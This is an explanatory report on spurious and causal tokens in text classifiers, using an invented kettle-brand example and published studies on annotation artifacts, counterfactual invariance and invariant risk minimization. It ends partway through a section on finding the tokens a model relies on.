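# Spurious and causal tokens in text classifiers, and why image-style data augmentation rarely carries over to text

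## What a text classifier learns from words, and what changes when the data change

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to catch junk mail, forums to find abusive comments, and shops to tell satisfied customers from angry ones. The correct category for a text is its *label*. A language model reads text in *tokens*, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. "Good" is usually one token, while an unusual brand name may break into two or three. Most research on the subject treats tokens as words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the choice of unit is part of the model, not the dataset.

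A modern text classifier learns from labelled texts, through a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its error on them. In the standard formulation, given by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, training selects the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set, where loss is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct label. Minimizing average loss does not separate words that express an opinion from words that merely appear alongside opinions. *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (He, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with six film reviews, in which the three positive ones end with an exclamation mark and the three negative ones do not. "Positive if it ends with an exclamation mark" and "positive if it recommends the film" fit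 these examples equally well. The two rules give different answers only on a review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

### The Orvella reviews

In an invented example, a shop has 1,000 product reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and wants a classifier that separates them. Each review names either a brand called Orvella or its one rival. The table gives the counts in the training data and after a product recall that damages Orvella's reputation.

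| Brand named | Training data: positive | Training data: negative | After the recall: positive | After the recall: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvella | 180 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Rival | 320 | 480 | 480 | 320 |

In the training data, Orvella occurs in 36% of the positive reviews and 4% of the negative ones. The *token weight* is the logarithm of how many times more often a token occurs in texts of one label than in texts of the other, so Orvella's weight is ln(0.36/0.04) = 2.20. The rival's is ln(0.64/0.96) = -0.41. A weight above zero is evidence for "positive", and one below zero for "negative". A rule based only on the brand would label every Orvella review positive and every review of the rival negative. It would correctly label 180 + 480 = 660 of the 1,000 reviews, or 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

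Ordinary training will exploit a gain of sixteen points over chance. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, gives each word a coefficient, adds up the coefficients of the words present and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose that all coefficients start at zero, so that every review starts with a predicted 50% chance of being positive. Each training step changes Orvella's coefficient in proportion to the label (1 or 0) minus the prediction, summed over the reviews that name Orvella. At the first step, the 180 positive reviews contribute +0.5 each and the 20 negative ones −0.5 each, for a total of +80. The coefficient stops rising only when the average prediction for Orvella reviews reaches 90%, the share that are positive. If the other words already brought the predictions to that level, the brand name would get no coefficient. But many reviews are lukewarm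 or oddly phrased, and for those the brand name still reduces the error.

If the brand name in the review "My Orvella kettle is useless" is replaced with a rival's, the review is exactly as negative as before. A *spurious token*, such as the brand name here, predicts the label in the training data even though changing it would not change the correct label. Changing "useless" to "superb" instead does flip the correct label, so "useless" is a *causal token*, one whose change can change the correct label when the rest of the text is held fixed.

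Not all researchers draw the line there, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) notes that the literature often uses "spurious correlations" without a clear or consistent definition. In the broadest proposal, *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise, because negation or sarcasm can overturn it and a competent reader would not decide on the word alone. Eisenstein replies with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", written where reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict praise, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the verdict, whereas replacing "amazing"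 with "greasy" reverses it.

Eisenstein's distinction is the more useful of the two for anyone who will run a classifier on unfamiliar data, because it separates the correlations that are likely to hold from those that are likely to fail. It also takes more work to apply. Nobody can tell from word counts alone which tokens are causal, so someone who understands the task has to decide, perhaps using a causal diagram of how the texts and labels came about.

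### What the recall does to the classifier

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The recall causes one. Orvella now appears in 20 positive and 180 negative reviews, and the rival appears in 480 positive and 320 negative ones. The brand-only rule is therefore right 20 + 320 = 340 times, or 34%, while the opposite rule would be right 66% of the time. The rule has not changed, and neither has the meaning of any word in the reviews.

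A spurious token or pattern that a trained model relies on is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The mechanism is the same in the Orvella problem, with a brand in place of the hospital and the share of happy customers in place of the pneumonia rate.

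Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing. That test could not have exposed the rule, because a random part of the Orvella reviews has the same nine-to-one ratio as the rest. More reviews from the same source would not help either. Gardner and colleagues model biased collection as a person who draws examples from a balanced pool and, whenever a given word appears with the "wrong" label, throws the example back with probability *r*. Among the examples that contain the word, the expected share with the favoured label is then 1/(2 - *r*), which is one half when *r* = 0 and 90%, Orvella's share, when *r* = 8/9. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the biased figure more precise.

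Splitting the reviews into groups exposes the rule. Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of label and attribute. In the Orvella example, the four groups are the positive and negative reviews of each brand. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. The brand-only rule scores 100% on positive Orvella reviews and on negative reviews of the rival, and 0% on the other two groups. The recall changed only the sizes of the groups, not these accuracies, so the number of reviews the rule gets wrong rose from 340 to 660. Worst-group accuracy was already 0% before the recall, when average accuracy was 66%.

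A realistic classifier also uses the other words in a review, so the brand name shifts its prediction but doesn't determine it alone. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". If the other words in a review add up to log-odds of -1.0, the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^1.0), or 27%, which makes the review mildly negative. If the review also names Orvella, the classifier adds 2.20, which raises the log-odds to 1.20 and the probability to 77%. After the recall, the correct weight for Orvella is ln(0.04/0.36) = -2.20, so the same review should get log-odds of -3.20 and a probability of about 4%, but a classifier with the old weight still gives it 77%.

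This sum assumes that the brand and the other words are independent once the label is known, but real reviews will often violate that assumption. If happy Orvella customers all praise the same handle, then "Orvella" and "handle" carry some of the same evidence, and adding both weights counts it twice. Trained models can allow for this overlap, so the influence a particular model gives the brand may differ from 2.20, which measures how much the brand predicts by itself.

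One remedy is *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training examples so that the model learns to ignore the alteration. The simplest example would be to copy each Orvella review, replace "Orvella" with the rival's name, and keep the same label. Text augmentation methods range from swapping synonyms to rewriting whole passages.

### The same pattern in real datasets

An early, well-documented case comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). For the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on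 the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where the same baseline scores about 35%.

The clues came from the workers' habits. Negating something is a quick way to contradict a sentence, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. "Cat" was another, probably because so many of the photographs behind SNLI showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns *annotation artifacts*. They divided the test examples into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems of the time scored 93.4% on the first set and 72.7% on the second. Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem, because if every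 contradiction containing "no" were removed, "no" would become a sign of the other two labels.

Later datasets support the explanation that these correlations come from writing habits. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, the three words most indicative of contradiction were all negations in sentences written by lay workers, but only one of the three was a negation in sentences written by experts. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports a similar imbalance in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where most claims with a negation carry the label "refutes". True claims with a negation, such as "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage", therefore form a small group that classifiers are prone to mislabel.

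*Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) gives counts for MultiNLI that can be compared directly with Orvella. Negation words occur in 11,158 contradictions and are absent from 57,498, while for entailments the figures are 1,521 and 67,376. These rates of 16.3% and 2.2% give a token weight of about 2.00, slightly below Orvella's 2.20. Unlike Orvella, a negation word is a causal token, because removing it can change the correct label. Slides by He pair "I love dogs" with "I don't love dogs", which is a contradiction, and then with "I don't love cats", which is neutral. The shortcut is to predict contradiction from the negation word without regard to the premise.

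Sagawa and colleagues measured this effect in BERT, a neural network first trained on large amounts of general text. After further training on MultiNLI, it scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral examples with negation words, which a model would mislabel if it treated "never" as a sign of contradiction.

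In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews and found "Spielberg" among the words with large positive coefficients. Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, but his name doesn't express praise, and the classifier may label negative reviews of a bad Spielberg film as positive. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, had a coefficient larger in magnitude than that of "failure". Wang and Culotta then removed the words that they predicted to be spurious. Performance rose by up to 20% on sentences where such words mislead, such as negative ones that mention Spielberg, and fell by about 20% on sentences where they help. Spurious tokens improve predictions as long as the data stay the same, so average accuracy gives no reason to remove them.

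Even words with almost no content can help a classifier predict a label. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, reduced reviews to their stop words (such as "and", "of" and "the"), shuffled them, and trained BERT on the result. It reached 68.7% accuracy on film reviews from IMDB and 77.3% on Yelp reviews, against 50% for guessing. When trained on the full IMDB text, BERT reached 94.2% on IMDB, but 82.1% on reviews from another film site and 71.2% on tweets. Stop words don't account for all of that drop, because BERT's predictions followed them only mildly. A network of the same design that had not been pretrained followed them much more.

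Recent evidence also suggests that a model may not exploit every correlation in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) removed surface features that correlate with labels from texts while preserving the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. Of ten such features in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later network of similar design, on six. On sentiment data they found no feature that the models exploited. The Spielberg coefficient comes from a logistic regression over word counts, so a pre-trained network would have to be tested directly to learn whether it gives a name the same influence.

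## When a brand name should count and when it should not

The best time to decide whether a token should count is before looking at the data, since almost any strong correlation seems reasonable once somebody has seen it. Four questions cover most cases:

1. Who or what assigns the correct label, and on what basis?
2. If somebody replaced the token with another of the same kind and left the rest of the text alone, would the correct label change?
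3. If it would change, does the token settle the label alone, or only together with other words?
4. If it would not change, why do the token and the label occur together, and will that reason still hold where the classifier is going to run?

### One name in three tasks

Suppose the shop wants to predict a customer's star rating from the text of the review. The customer bases the rating on how the kettle performed, so the brand name is spurious, as in the original example.

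A brand affects the rating through the quality of its kettles. If Orvella made better kettles than its rival before the recall, a customer who had bought the rival's instead would have been more likely to be disappointed, write a worse review and give fewer stars. Swapping only the brand name in a finished review changes the text, which is all the classifier receives, but not the customer's experience or the stars they gave.

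The brand name can still be useful evidence. "Arrived on Tuesday, it's the Orvella" contains no opinion, but as long as 90% of Orvella reviews are positive, "positive" is the best guess at the stars. That guess is based on the product's reputation, though, and a shop that reads reviews to find out when a product has gone bad needs a classifier that doesn't assume the product is good. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) leaves the analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious for a particular use.

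Now suppose that the shop forwards each complaint to the manufacturer responsible. Replacing the name in "My Orvella kettle leaks" changes the correct destination, so here the name is a causal token, and often the only one in the text. If a fifth of the complaints concern Orvella, as a fifth of the reviews do, a classifier that doesn't use the name and has no other clue to the maker can do no better than send everything to the rival, which would be right 80% of the time but would misdirect every Orvella complaint. A complaint that mentions Orvella can still belong with the rival, as in "I replaced my Orvella with the other brand, and now the new one leaks."

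The third case is a country where nobody sells Orvella. If the name never occurs there, its weight does no direct harm, although a classifier that relied on it has less evidence to use. But if "orvella" is a local word for something else, say a spout, a rating classifier with the old weight adds 2.20 to the log-odds of every review that mentions a spout, and a routing classifier sends complaints about spouts to a company that has never traded in the country. Because a string that determines the label in one country can be irrelevant to it in another, the builder has to ask the second question again for each new market.

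### Why the name and the label occur together

If the swap does not change the label, the fourth question is where the correlation came from. One possible source is a common cause. The kettle a customer owns affects both the brand name they type and the stars they give. Veitch and colleagues give another example, in which people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes. Book reviews would then have both warmer language and more "helpful" votes, so the two would be correlated even if warmth did not make a review more helpful.

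Selection can produce the same pattern. In another example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high scores in the dataset but not among films in general. Selection could also explain the Orvella figures. If customers had written 180 positive and 180 negative Orvella reviews, and the shop had deleted 160 of the negative ones at the company's request, the remaining 180 positive and 20 negative reviews would give the token the same weight without any difference in quality.

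*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes a third mechanism, in which the label produces the feature. For example, a review form might ask for the star rating first, then offer anyone who picks five stars the opening "I love my Orvella because". In a real case, crowd workers used "nobody" and "never" when they had to write a contradiction.

Knowing which mechanism links a brand name to the label is useful because different events break each one. A recall or a new factory changes the link that runs through product quality, a new moderation policy changes which texts are selected, and a redesigned form removes the ready-made phrase.

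### Text first or label first

It also matters whether the text or the label came first. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) calls a task *causal* if the text came first and somebody produced the label from it, and *anti-causal* if the label came first and gave rise to the text. (This is different from a token being causal, and both kinds of task can contain causal tokens.) Summarization and grammatical tagging are causal, since a person reads a text and then writes the summary or the tags. Guessing an author's attributes from their prose is anti-causal. Recognizing a writer's intent can be either, depending on whether the writer declared it beforehand or another person inferred it afterwards. Complaint routing can also be either. It is anti-causal if customers choose a manufacturer from a menu and then describe the fault, and causal if a clerk reads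 the complaint and picks the manufacturer.

The causal direction is less clear for star ratings. Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anti-causal, reasoning that a customer has a feeling and writes to express it. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes three processes: the customer chooses a rating and then justifies it, the customer describes the experience and then evaluates it, or an outside annotator infers what the customer felt.

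In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to infer from existing reviews whether the text or the star rating came first. They relied on the peak-end rule from psychology, which says that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in each review. They inferred that the text came first if the stars were closer to the average of all the sentences, and that the rating came first if the stars were closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. The evidence is weak, because nobody asked the reviewers, the method needs reviews of at least five sentences, and a measure that carried no information could also split the data roughly in half. Still, it gives a builder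 reason not to assume that the order is the same in all reviews.

The causal direction affects what is likely to stay fixed when the data change. In a causal task, the rule that leads from text to label can stay the same when the mix of texts changes. In an anti-causal task, the stable part is how people with a given opinion write, and the probability of a label given a text also depends on how common the label is. Grunenwald and colleagues derive this from Bayes' theorem. For example, if the share of positive reviews falls from 50% to 20% while happy and unhappy customers write as before, the correct log-odds of every review fall by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A review whose correct log-odds were 0.50, or a 62% chance of being positive, now has correct log-odds of -0.89, or 29%, so a classifier that still predicts 62% is wrong even if it uses no spurious tokens.

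### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turn the swap test into a formal requirement. Let *Z* be the factor that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be what the text would be if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else stayed the same. A classifier *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for every pair of values *z* and *z*′.

The meaning of *X*(*z*′) depends on whether *Z* is the product or the word. If *Z* is the kettle the customer bought, *X*(*z*′) is the review the same customer would have written about the rival's kettle. That review might be much angrier, and a classifier that gave both reviews the same answer would be wrong. If *Z* is only the name printed in the review, *X*(*z*′) is the same review with another name in it. A rating classifier should be invariant to that change, but invariance would be a defect in the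 routing classifier.

Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written review, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet in observed data. In an anti-causal task, its outputs must be independent of *Z* among texts with the same label. For example, positive Orvella reviews must have the same distribution of scores as positive reviews of the rival, and likewise for negative reviews. In a causal task where a common cause links *Z* to the label, the outputs must be independent of *Z* across all texts. In a causal task where selection creates the link and the link is purely spurious, the outputs must again be independent of *Z* among texts with the same label.

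These conditions usually conflict. A perfect classifier satisfies the within-label condition because it labels every review correctly, whatever the brand. But 90% of Orvella reviews are positive and only 40% of the rival's are, so the same classifier violates overall independence. To satisfy it, a classifier would have to call the same share of each brand's reviews positive. The share that produces the fewest errors is 40%, which mislabels 100 of the 200 Orvella reviews and lowers accuracy across both brands by ten points. A builder who gets the causal direction wrong may therefore lose substantial accuracy by enforcing the wrong kind of invariance.

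Veitch and colleagues added a penalty to BERT's training loss that grows with the distance between the score distributions that should match under the condition. In one test, they replaced "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews with tagged versions such as "thexxxxx", so that the tag was correlated with the rating. They then reversed the tag in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The within-label penalty, which suits this anti-causal data, reduced the rate to 1.4%. The lowest rate with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty also reduced accuracy.

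In another test, Veitch and colleagues made real sentiment the feature the model should ignore. The model predicted whether readers had found a review helpful in the causal version, and whether the product carried a "Clothing" tag in the anti-causal version. They varied how strongly sentiment was associated with the label. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as that association reversed, ending below chance in the causal version. The penalty matched to each version gave the best accuracy under the shift, but lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set. Applying the overall penalty to the anti-causal data made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty.

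Matching distributions is still a weaker condition than invariance. Changing the name could raise the scores of half the Orvella reviews and lower the rest, and the distributions might still match. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the best invariant classifier on the training data is also the best invariant classifier after a shift that preserves the causal structure and the overall share of each label. The recall is such a shift, since half of all reviews are positive before and after it. But a classifier that is not invariant may perform better. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because enthusiasm then affects helpfulness through the detail, a classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the detail too, even where it would be useful in every market.

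### Whether any single word should count

Under the second question, "useless" should count and "Orvella" should not. Gardner and colleagues regard every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, so they would treat the two words alike. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, each has a 50% probability given "Orvella", "useless" or any other word. Only combinations of words then carry information about the label.

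Their reason depends on the dataset's purpose. They concede that exploiting the link between "amazing" and praise is useful for classifying film reviews accurately. They object when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, because a high score could then reflect how often people choose certain words. Part of the disagreement with Eisenstein is therefore about whether the dataset is for building a classifier or for testing understanding.

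Eisenstein has the better argument about whether the standard is attainable. He sets up a miniature language in which every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". Pizza and sushi are equally common subjects, and a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, so α controls how strongly pizza is associated with positive sentences. Orvella's 90% corresponds to α = 0.8. Balancing the data makes α zero, so the subject no longer predicts the label.

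The other two parts, the verb and the adjective, are harder to neutralize. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that use a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") rather than a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). Let β₋ be the share of negative sentences that use a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective. The verb carries no information about the label only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective carries none only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only if each share is one half, which would require half of all satisfied customers to write "wasn't disappointing". If both shares are a more natural 95%, favourable adjectives occur in 95% of positive sentences and 5% of negative ones. Nobody would call such data biased, yet these adjectives get a token weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which is larger than Orvella's.

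A word can also matter without being correlated with the label. In the miniature language, when both shares are one half, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein advises concentrating on words that do predict the label but could, on a plausible causal account, be replaced without changing it. In the rating task, this includes "Orvella" but not "amazing".

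Gardner and colleagues still have a point about negation. Its frequency varies between datasets, and a classifier that treats "delicious" as praise whatever verb precedes it will fail wherever people often write "isn't delicious". The third question is about this situation, which *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes precise with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were replaced with something else. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature might appear.

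A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because removing it often changes the label, but adding it to an arbitrary text doesn't reliably produce a particular label. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so they call both kinds of feature spurious. In this report's terms, "not" is a causal token that a model can misuse.

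There are exceptions to these averages. Joshi and colleagues mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title determines the sentiment. The name also matters in "This kettle is no Orvella", since replacing it with that of a notoriously bad brand would turn a complaint into faint praise. To estimate how common such sentences are, Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model replace the word with others and asking people to label the results. They admit that this is expensive and that knowledge of the task is often enough. For a single brand, a developer could swap the name in fifty reviews and read them in an afternoon.

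Joshi and colleagues tested how this distinction affects training by comparing an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in MultiNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they tied to the neutral label. The necessary one was *lexical overlap*, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Overlap is necessary for entailment because replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. They split the examples by each feature, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about the same on both groups for "!!" but differed widely for overlap, even though balancing had removed the correlation between overlap and the label. Entailments with few shared words often need knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, and balancing the labels doesn't supply it. They also tried to erase each feature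 from the model's internal representation of the text. Erasing "!!" did little harm, while erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the hardest examples.

Irrelevant and necessary tokens also need different tests. A tester can swap an irrelevant token and require the same prediction. Swapping a necessary token should often change the prediction, so the tester has to hold the token fixed and vary the context, and the result then depends on which contexts the tester chooses. For example, RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of high-overlap non-entailments in HANS, a test set built around constructions such as the passive voice, and on 93.6% of those in MultiNLI itself. A fair test of the routing classifier would include complaints that mention both brands, and a builder should expect the score to vary with how convoluted those complaints are.

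### What it costs to ignore a name

Even when a name should not count, getting a model to ignore it can reduce accuracy. Film reviews are convenient for measuring this loss. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) built a dataset called ActorCorr by replacing some of the actors' names in IMDB reviews. They put one arbitrarily chosen actor's name mostly or only in positive reviews and another's in negative ones. The names are irrelevant by the swap test, because changing them does not change the reviewer's opinion of the film.

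Altering very few training reviews was enough to make GPT-2, an early language model, misclassify reviews because of an actor's name. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained the names, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the "negative" one. On negative reviews, it fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the "positive" actor. Eshuijs and colleagues report that at 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name.

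Grunenwald and colleagues used the same dataset to test *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), a training method that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM needs data from at least two *environments*, which are sources with their own correlations, such as two shops. Ordinary training pools the environments, whereas IRM looks for a way of scoring texts whose loss in each environment can't be reduced by scaling all the scores up or down. The usual version multiplies the log-odds by a number *w*, fixed at 1, and calculates how fast each environment's loss would change if *w* changed. It then squares that rate, multiplies it by a penalty weight λ, and adds the result to the loss.

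IRM's penalty discourages a classifier from relying on a brand name whose link to the label varies between shops. Suppose that 90% of Orvella reviews are positive in one shop and 70% in another, and that the classifier has only the name to go on. Pooled training settles on 80%, or log-odds of 1.39, which is too low for the first shop and too high for the second. As the log-odds are scaled up, the loss changes at a rate of -0.139 in the first shop and +0.139 in the second. With λ = 100, the penalty is 100 × (0.139² + 0.139²), or about 3.8, on top of a combined loss of 1.0. Ignoring the name gives log-odds of zero, a combined loss of 1.39 and no penalty, so IRM gives the name almost no weight. If the share were 90% in both shops, the penalty would vanish and IRM would keep the name. It would also keep the name in the routing task, because "Orvella" points to Orvella in every shop.

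For ActorCorr, Grunenwald and colleagues put Morgan Freeman's name into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones, in 5% of the training data. The names agreed with the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They tested each review in its original form, with the agreeing name, and with the misleading name. Ordinary training reached an accuracy of 0.870 when the name agreed and 0.574 when it misled. IRM with λ = 100 scored 0.726 and 0.671, so the name mattered far less. But on the original reviews, IRM scored 0.716, compared with 0.759 for ordinary training.

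Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the name will mislead. Among reviews that contain one of the two names, IRM gains 9.7 points on the misleading cases and loses 14.4 on the others, so it is more accurate overall only if the name misleads in more than about 60% of them. The Orvella rule misleads in 34% of reviews before the recall and 66% after it. If the ActorCorr accuracies carried over, ordinary training would score 77% before the recall and 67% after it, while IRM would score 71% and 69%. Someone who cares about average accuracy would need to be fairly sure that a reversal was coming before choosing IRM, while someone who cares about the worst-served group would choose it with much less certainty.

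The full results show that a weaker penalty is often better. The "drop" columns give the accuracy lost by adding the misleading name to a review.

| Training | Accuracy over all three versions | Drop on negative reviews (Freeman inserted) | Drop on positive reviews (Sandler inserted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.739 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.179 | 0.114 |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 0.740 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
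| IRM, λ = 50 | 0.732 | 0.134 | 0.031 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.124 | -0.001 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.148 | -0.051 |

At λ = 100 the drop on positive reviews is negative, so inserting Sandler's name made the classifier more accurate on them. The penalty reversed the name's influence instead of removing it. The average of the two drops is 0.049, the lowest of any setting, but only because the two errors partly cancel. Setting λ to 75 gives higher accuracy and smaller effects on both kinds of review. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names may carry associations of unequal strength from the encoder's earlier training, so the same penalty suppresses them at different rates. A well-known brand could cause the same problem, though an invented one like Orvella would have no such associations.

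IRM did much better on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of roughly 400,000 short biographies labeled with the subject's profession and gender. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for those with dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), whose text already contained better clues than gender. For attorney and paralegal, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is below chance.

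These are favourable conditions for IRM. The test reverses the correlation completely, and Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the training labels so that gender could compete with the vocabulary of each profession as a predictor. They froze the encoder, a small version of BERT, and trained only a single layer on top. Most builders train the whole network, which can more easily satisfy the penalty without learning anything that carries over. They also constructed the environments themselves, so that the unwanted correlation varied while the share of each label stayed the same. In earlier work, Dranker and colleagues found little benefit from IRM when the environments were MultiNLI's genres of text.

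## Finding the tokens a model relies on

After deciding which tokens should count, a builder still has to find out which ones the trained model uses. This takes three kinds of evidence. Word counts show whether a token correlates with the label. Knowledge of the task, or data from other sources, helps show whether the correlation is spurious. Showing that the model depends on the token requires editing the text and measuring how the prediction changes.

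### Measuring the correlation

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often a token and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a token *t* and a label *y*, it is ln[p(*t*, *y*) / (p(*t*) p(*y*))]. Orvella occurs in 20% of the reviews and half of all reviews are positive, so 10% of reviews would be positive and name Orvella if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is 18%, so Orvella's PMI with the positive label is ln(0.18/0.10) = 0.59. Its PMI with the negative label is ln(0.02/0.10) = -1.61. Orvella's token weight is the difference between the two, 2.20.

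The *odds ratio* compares the odds of a positive review when the token is present with the odds when it is absent. Those odds are 180 to 20 for Orvella and 320 to 480 for the rival, so the odds ratio is (180 × 480)/(20 × 320) = 13.5. Its natural logarithm, 2.60, is the gap between Orvella's weight and the rival's. In a classifier that adds up token weights, replacing "Orvella" with the rival's name lowers the log-odds by that amount.

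Both measures are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in one positive review and nowhere else has a PMI of ln 2 = 0.69 with the positive label, more than Orvella's, and an infinite odds ratio. Fisher's exact test guards against this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided. This would happen half the time for a word that occurs once, but far less than once in a billion times for Orvella. But testing 10,000 words unrelated to the label at the usual 5% level could flag about 500 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tightens the threshold so that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words stays below a chosen level.

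Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, use conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the label once the token is known. With two labels, it ranges from 0 bits, when the token determines the label, to 1 bit, when the token gives no information about it. The entropy is 0.47 bits for Orvella and 0.97 for the rival. They define a token as spurious if its entropy is much lower than other tokens', but a word like "useless" would also meet that definition. They acknowledge that some such correlations are meaningful and study only tokens with no bearing on the task.

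### Judging whether the correlation is spurious

One source of further evidence is a second dataset for the same task. "Terrible" is bad news in reviews of films, restaurants and kettles, whereas "Spielberg" is useful only for films. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turned this idea into a three-step search:

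1. They ranked words by importance to a BERT classifier, using its attention weights, which govern how much each token contributes to the representation that the classifier reads. They marked down rare words.
2. They ran the same classifier on a second dataset, rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and looked for words that mattered much more in the first dataset than in the second.
3. They replaced each remaining word with similar ones and kept the words whose replacement changed the classifier's accuracy most.

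Three crowd workers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words they judged to be shortcuts. SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | Important to the model | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

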